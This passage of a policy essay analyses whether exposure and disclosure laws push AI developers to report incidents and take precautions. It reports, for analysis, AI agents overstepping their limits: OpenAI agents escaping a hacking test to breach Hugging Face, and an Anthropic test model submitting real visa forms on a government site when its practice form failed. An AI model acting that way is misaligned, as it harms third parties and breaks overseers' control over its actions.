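Suppose the lawsuit leads other developers to expect an extra 200 in legal costs from any incident that becomes public, so that D rises from 100 to 300. If K stays at 150, the threshold for reporting rises from 0.4 to 0.67. K would have to triple to 450 to bring the threshold back to 0.4.

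The lawsuit may raise K too, because the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding incidents and obstructing its investigation. A court could treat concealment as much worse than the attack. But if it punishes OpenAI mainly for what the company revealed, other developers will have a good reason to keep secret any incident that only their own staff know about.

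## Which lessons carry over to AI companies, and which do not?

An AI developer has little in common with a militia commander, but whether exposure can restrain either one depends on the same four conditions: how likely exposure is, whether an audience is willing to penalize the violation, how much the violator gains from it, and how much control the violator has over the conduct. The table compares developers with three groups that researchers have studied closely.

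| | Employers near an OSHA press release | Governments that joined the ICC | Rebel leaders | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of exposure | Inspectors can visit but rarely do | Journalists and campaigners watch, but some abuse stays hidden | Often low in remote areas | High for missing documents, low for internal tests |
| Audience | Workers, especially where unions are strong | Donors, courts, local groups | Foreign sponsors, if any | Many possible critics, few who have imposed large costs |
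| Gain from the violation | The price of a guardrail | Small or large | Sometimes survival | Small for some precautions, very large for a pause |
| Control | Nearly complete | Usually good | Varies | Good over tests and releases, partial over what a model does |

### The chance of exposure

Anyone can notice when a company releases a model without a system card, just as they can when a government fails to file a regular report it owes the UN. A company can hide what happens in its private tests much more easily, as a commander can by keeping witnesses out of the area. OSHA can send an inspector into a factory, but the state AI laws rely on what companies report and, in Illinois, on an auditor the company hires.

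The public has not yet learned much from those reports. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, points out that people learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies that chose to disclose them, and companies whose systems the agents had breached. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws by then.

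Outsiders can encounter an AI incident without recognising it. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model's task was to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. The department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. An official looking at an incomplete form would have had little reason to suspect an AI company, which is why GovAI wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer.

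Outsiders may also understand the evidence too late. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026), researchers pointed out the early warning signs only in September, after they had learned of the attack.

### Have customers, investors or insurers punished AI companies?

Consumers have reacted sharply at least once. On 28 February 2026, after OpenAI made a deal with the US Department of War, the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app rose 295% in a day, according to *ChatGPT uninstalls surge amidst deal with US Department of War* (Sensor Tower, 2026). Anthropic had turned down a partnership with the department, and its app soon passed ChatGPT in the App Store, according to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The loss of users may still have been small. If one user in 1,000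 normally deletes the app on a given day, a 295% rise makes it about four in 1,000. People were also objecting to a deliberate decision that was easy to understand, whereas a failure inside a test environment is not deliberate or easy to understand.

Businesses do not seem to have turned away from OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Ramp, which provides company credit cards, tracks what its American customers spend on AI. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported on Ramp's data on 24 August, about a month after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack. By October the public also knew about the Medicare breach and several other cases. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 40.6% of Ramp's customers paid OpenAI that month, the same share as in September, and that spending on its models rose 2.1%. Spending on Anthropic's models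 rose 0.5%. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, and a better product may have made up for some lost trust.

SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, grew fastest in October, when the share of Ramp's customers paying it rose by 2.2 percentage points to 6.3%. The Future of Life Institute had given Grok's developer an F for safety in July, but that evidently didn't put many of these buyers off.

Kharazian also reports that 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues. A few large customers could therefore hurt either company badly, much as a few donors can hurt a government that depends on aid. But Simmons found that governments rarely punish partners they need, and a company whose engineers use a model all day similarly needs the model's developer.

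Some deployers appear to have instead become more careful with the product. Among surveyed organisations that used autonomous agents, the share that let them make some changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or were preparing to do so within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The drop followed OpenAI's admission, but the two surveys may have reached different kinds of organisation. If the change is real, it makes accidents at the deployers less likely without costing the developers much.

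The evidence on investors is mixed. Researchers usually measure their reaction with an event study, which compares a share's actual price movement with an estimate of how it would have moved without the news. If a share falls 3% on a day when the market's movement would predict a fall of 1%, the abnormal return is −2%. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) applied this method to 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the companies lost value. Losses were larger for small firms and for more recent failures. Accuracy failures caused the largest losses, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. Investors seem to care most about whether a product works and least about fairness, the kind of failure that *Gender Shades* exposed.

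*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger average loss of 21%, but it covers only five firms. For example, if one firm lost 80% and the other four lost about 6% each, the average would be the same. Other financial firms lost only 0.13% over three days.

Event studies can also exaggerate effects. Share prices swing more widely on days with big news, and several companies may suffer incidents in the same week, so chance movements can look like a pattern. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Marechal, Celeny and colleagues corrected for both problems and found no significant market-wide loss after cyber incidents between 2012 and 2022. Song and colleagues' result might shrink under the same corrections. In any case, OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when the Hugging Face attack came out.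 Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October, which will give it a larger audience of investors, but they may not learn much from its filings. Oxford Economics' *Mapping the unknown* finds that companies describe AI risk there in generic terms, with little information on how often incidents happen or how bad they are.

Staff may be a stronger audience, as workers apparently were for employers near a facility named in an OSHA press release. AI developers rely on researchers whom their rivals would gladly hire. OpenAI's researchers raised concerns before the company decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, although they were responding to what they saw at work, not to a news story.

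Insurers have reacted by seeking to exclude AI damages from corporate policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of these requests. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes the same trend. Losing cover gives a business some reason to be careful, because it must pay for its own accidents. But a blanket exclusion applies to careful and careless businesses alike, so it doesn't reward care. Insurers use blanket exclusions partly because they can't see how their clients use AI.

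The exclusions also mainly affect deployers. Developers' standard contracts usually limit what they owe a business customer to about a year's fees, though several cover customers against copyright claims. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, far less than the claims against it. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worries about AI insurance will prove exaggerated and that a market will develop as it did for cyberattacks. A few specialist insurers already offer cover if the client passes safety checks, but only up to $25 million to $50 million each.

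The largest penalty among these examples came from an ordinary copyright claim, which Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. That is 1,500 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. Courts can clearly hurt an AI developer financially where the law already prohibits specific conduct.

### Accidents, precautions and the race

A commander orders a massacre, but nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack on Hugging Face. Fear of exposure can't prevent an accident directly. It can only make a company take more precautions beforehand, so the inequality needs a different form. A company that weighs only costs takes a precaution when

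(a₀ − a₁)(H + q(L + S)) > c

where a₀ is the chance of an accident without the precaution, a₁ the chance with it, H the damage to the company itself, q the chance that outsiders learn of the accident, and c the cost of the precaution. L and S are still the legal and social costs.

Suppose sealing off a test environment costs 2 and cuts the chance of an accident from 5% to 1%. An accident would cost the company 10, and exposure would cost it another 100. If q, the chance that an accident is exposed, is 0.5, the precaution saves 0.04 × (10 + 50) = 2.4 on average, so the company takes it. If q is 0.1, the precaution saves only 0.04 × (10 + 10) = 0.8, so the company skips it. A manager deciding whether to delay a test makes roughly this judgement, though few companies do the calculation.

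The company must also have a realistic idea of a₀. OpenAI's leaders didn't understand the signs that their staff had seen in May, so they probably thought an attack was much less likely than it was. An accident at another company can correct such a mistake. A rival that reads about Hugging Face may seal off its own tests even if OpenAI loses no customers, because it has learned about the risk.

Johnson's study suggests a way to deter violations without waiting for an accident. OSHA could publicise a missing guardrail before anyone fell. Similarly, if inspectors had a 10% chance of finding an unsealed test environment, and the developer lost 30 from the resulting publicity, the expected loss of 3 would exceed the cost of sealing it. Inspectors would need an agreed rule about what a safe test looks like. In October the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two American security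 agencies published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training, but they are voluntary.

Developers have good control over test precautions, such as when to run a test, what it can connect to and who watches it. They have less control over whether a model will obey them, much as Obasanjo had limited control over Nigeria's militias. When nobody knows how to repair a fault, exposure can only push the company to delay or withhold the model, which is the most expensive response.

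How much a developer loses by delaying a release depends on what its rivals do. Suppose a developer would lose 50 from a three-month delay if its rivals went ahead and 10 if they all had to wait, and that releasing the model without adequate safeguards would bring an expected loss of 30 from exposure. The developer would release the model if it decided alone, but would prefer to wait if a rule held everyone back. An employer deciding whether to buy a guardrail rarely faces this problem. The dependence on rivals also explains why the leading developers could make pauses conditional on their competitors' behaviour without obviously acting in bad faith.

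Because there are so few firms, each developer hears about the others' incidents. But customers who want to leave one developer after an incident will find that its main rivals have had incidents too.

Deployers look much more like OSHA's neighbouring firms. There are thousands of them, many use similar tools for similar jobs, and the fix is often simple, such as having a person approve changes to a live system. A hospital that learns of a fault in another hospital's diagnostic model can check its own that week. But New York City's hiring law is a warning that exposure also fails with deployers when outsiders can't tell which of them use which tools.

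### Checking what companies say

Most proposed remedies try to reduce the company's control over the facts, and the most ambitious is independent verification. Illinois requires a yearly audit, but CSIS objects that developers could choose friendly auditors and file the paperwork, because the state neither licenses the auditors nor sets standards for their independence. CSIS would prefer that the state license independent verifiers and give their findings weight in court.

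Connecticut enacted a version in June 2026. From July 2027 it can license up to five organisations to check AI systems, and companies that volunteer for the checks get evidence they can use if somebody sues them. A bill in Ohio would go further by presuming that a verified company isn't liable for harms of the kind the verifier checked. It would also ban the verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check.

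Nobody yet knows whether these schemes reduce accidents. The University of Connecticut will evaluate the state's pilot. Fathom, the non-profit that devised the verifier scheme, sponsored the CSIS research, so that research's favorable conclusions about the idea deserve somewhat less weight. Legal protection gives companies a reason to invite checks, but it also leaves a company that passes a weak check with less to fear from a lawsuit.

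A less expensive remedy is to make companies keep the evidence. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that the three state laws require reports but don't specify what investigation must follow or which records a company must preserve. GovAI recommends rules on both, with independent investigators for sufficiently serious incidents. OpenAI's experience supports the recommendation on records, since the company found many of its older incidents by searching months of logs. If it had deleted those logs, OpenAI and the organisations it warned might never have known about those incidents. A duty to keep records also raises the chance that a lie will come out later, even if no investigator looks at the records now.

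Employees can reveal information that records don't contain. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess the most serious risks, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. An engineer who happens to notice agents using the internet without permission may not be covered, though that is the sort of person who sees a warning sign first. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* had already criticized the advice behind the law for falling short of international best practice.

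Penalties for false statements are attractive because they make hiding an incident worse for a company without making it worse to admit one. In the reporting inequality, K rises and D does not change. The penalties have to be large enough for companies to notice, and SB 53's $1 million maximum probably isn't. These penalties also don't prevent vague statements. The SEC has taken action against companies that misrepresented their use of AI, yet the risk sections of company filings remain generic, according to Oxford Economics.

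### Reporting to learn, or publicity to shame?

Aviation offers a different model, which encourages people to report mistakes by giving them limited protection from penalties. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send in tens of thousands of reports a year describing near misses, and NASA removes anything that identifies the sender. CSIS and 37 insurance specialists and researchers, some of them from Anthropic and OpenAI, want a similar database for AI incidents.

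The number of reports is good evidence that confidentiality makes people talk, but not that it made flying safer, because so much else about aircraft and training has changed since 1976. Anonymity is also harder to provide for the leading AI developers. Removing a pilot's name hides one person among thousands, but a report about hundreds of agents escaping from a hacking test could come from only a handful of companies. Anonymity should work much better for deployers, since a report that a chatbot gave a patient the wrong dose could come from any of thousands of clinics.

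CSIS argues that AI incidents are easier to share than cyberattacks, since the news that a model invented a medical code doesn't help a criminal. That is true of many deployers' mistakes, but less so when agents break into other companies' systems, because the details might show others how to do the same.

Confidential reporting conflicts with shaming. The reporting inequality implies that harsher publicity encourages both precautions and concealment. Complete secrecy would bring in more reports, but customers, staff and journalists could no longer put pressure on companies. It could also prevent other developers from learning from the reports. For example, a company that had read about a flaw in a contractor's test environment might have checked its own tests.

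Protected reporting and public exposure conflict less if they apply to different things. CSIS suggests voluntary, anonymous reports for routine incidents and compulsory reports for severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. GovAI proposes making near misses reportable too, testing legal protection for companies that come forward early, and then checking that they made the repairs they promised. Publicity could be reserved for serious harm, concealment and known faults that a company left alone. A developer that reported a near miss would then have little reason to fear publicity, unless it restarted the same tests unchanged.

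American officials haven't settled on either approach. After Anthropic's disclosure in October, a new White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm quickly. Days later, the task force put a senior Department of War official in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to the federal government. Hoefer thinks AI's harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from the same factual record, but if only federal officials could read that record, no one else could use it to pressure companies.

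### A sound first step, or a substitute for limits?

Supporters of SB 53 defend it as a way to find out what stricter rules should contain. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, warns that legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, and that people may get hurt if they wait. The report treats SB 53's disclosures as a source of evidence for later rules. It calls the law a "critical first step" and says it should not be the last. It also argues that California should build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure officials get enough information about serious incidents. Singer co-wrote the 2025 advice to the governor with Bommasani and colleagues, so the report partly defends an approach he helped create.

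The case for disclosure is strongest where nobody knows the right rule. A legislator in 2024 could hardly have specified how to contain hundreds of cooperating agents. But this approach depends on disclosure producing evidence, and so far it has produced little evidence about incidents, since even the Hugging Face attack fell below California's reporting threshold. Published frameworks have been more useful, since they let the Midas Project notice OpenAI's missing risk tiers.

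Opponents worry that disclosure laws take the place of limits. A company can obey most of the law by publishing its risks and going ahead anyway, and legislators can tell voters that they have dealt with the problem. Rubenstein's *The Myth of Inevitability* (2026) argues that unless Congress acts, the states have a political opening and a moral duty to protect people's safety. Nothing in the research on exposure shows that passing a disclosure law makes a stricter one less likely. New York and Illinois copied California's law within a year, and Illinois added the audits that California had dropped, which is some evidence against the worry.

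The research does support the opponents on another point. With OSHA's press releases, the water reports and the ICC, outsiders could identify violations of binding rules that the violators hadn't written. Some AI precautions, such as isolating tests of a model's hacking ability from the internet, are already understood well enough for this kind of rule. Legislators could leave less settled questions to disclosure for now.
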